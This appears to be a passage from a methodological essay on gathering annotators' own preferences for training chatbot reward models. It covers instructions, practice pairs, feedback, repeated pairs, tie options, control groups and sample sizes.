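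Coyne mainly recommends dividing the work and giving each part to the people best suited to it. Programmers could check code against a written standard, while a broad sample of people says which explanation they find clearer. This seems better than having one group do both, although someone still has to decide how to weigh a clear explanation against a small bug. The developer should also disclose which decisions she has kept for herself. Coyne warns that a company could choose annotators who agree with it, then claim that its chatbot reflects the public's views and so shift responsibility for the chatbot's behaviour.

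### A procedure for collecting people's own preferences

The following steps are for a developer who wants to know what annotators themselves prefer. The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, several of which involved auctions or other kinds of labelling.

The developer should begin by telling annotators that she will use their labels to train a chatbot to give more responses like the ones they choose, and that she wants their own views. In the Osaka auctions, a short explanation of what was in bidders' interest more than doubled truthful bidding. But Treiman and colleagues found that people often change their answers when they believe they are teaching an AI. The developer should therefore ask annotators which response they would rather receive. OpenAI suggested much the same question in its instructions for borderline cases.

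She should then test whether annotators can apply the instructions, not just repeat them. In auctions, knowing the rules wasn't enough, but Serizawa and colleagues' quiz with hints helped. She could ask annotators what they should mark if they prefer the short answer but think the company prefers the long one.

Next, annotators should practise on pairs with clear answers, such as one where the first response answers the user's question and the second answers a different question. Like golden questions, these pairs can reveal guessing without penalising unusual tastes. One round of practice may not be enough. The annotators in *When Reviews Disagree* needed about three, though their task was more complicated.

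Feedback should cover the task and not the annotator's opinions. An instructor can tell her that she overlooked a wrong dose in the second response, but shouldn't tell her that the response is too blunt. People readily adopt an instructor's criteria, even ones they disagree with, as in the delivery van experiment. Group discussions carry the same risk, so they should focus on facts and what the instructions mean.

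During the real work, the developer should repeat some pairs after a delay and with the responses in the opposite order, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. Averages can't replace this check. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the average score was almost exactly zero, so annotators as a group didn't favour the first or second response, but the average would also have been zero if half had always leaned towards the first and half towards the second. Annotators shouldn't lose their jobs over a few changed answers, because careful people also change their minds about close comparisons.

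Annotators should also be able to say that they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators checked whether source texts supported claims, and they agreed less about claims on which they had expressed uncertainty, so their doubts were informative. Separate options for "equally good" and "I can't judge" would be better still, since only the first is a judgment of the responses. Some annotators will choose these options to avoid work, but they will probably do so even on pairs with clear answers, where the developer can catch them.

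OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's labellers to mark ties but then dropped the ties from the reward model's training data. Counting each tie as half a win for each response would record that the annotator saw little difference between them.

Finally, the developer should randomly choose some recruits to get only the basic instructions, and have them label the same pairs as the trained recruits. Otherwise, she can't separate the effect of training from that of practice. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), graduate students divided citizens' comments into separate arguments. After a third of the work, most of them met to discuss difficult cases, and their average disagreement about where to divide the comments then fell from 0.10 to 0.08. The researchers credit the meeting, but the students had also become more experienced.

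Even with a comparison group, a change in people's labels isn't necessarily an improvement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared the labels that 25 people, including psychologists, teachers, parents and teenagers, gave in different rounds of a project on social influence. Because nobody knew the correct labels, the researchers didn't assume without further evidence that it was better for people to identify more influence, or less.

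Pairs with clear answers help show whether training has taught annotators the task or changed their taste. If training raises accuracy on those pairs from 85% to 95% and the share of people choosing concise answers on other pairs stays at 62%, the training has probably taught the task without changing anyone's taste. If that share rises to 75%, annotators may have started noticing padding they had overlooked, or they may have picked up the instructor's taste. Written reasons like those in *OSReward* could help distinguish between these two explanations.

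Smaller shifts take more labels to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65%, the developer would need about 1,500 independent labels from each group, and more in practice because labels from the same person tend to be alike.
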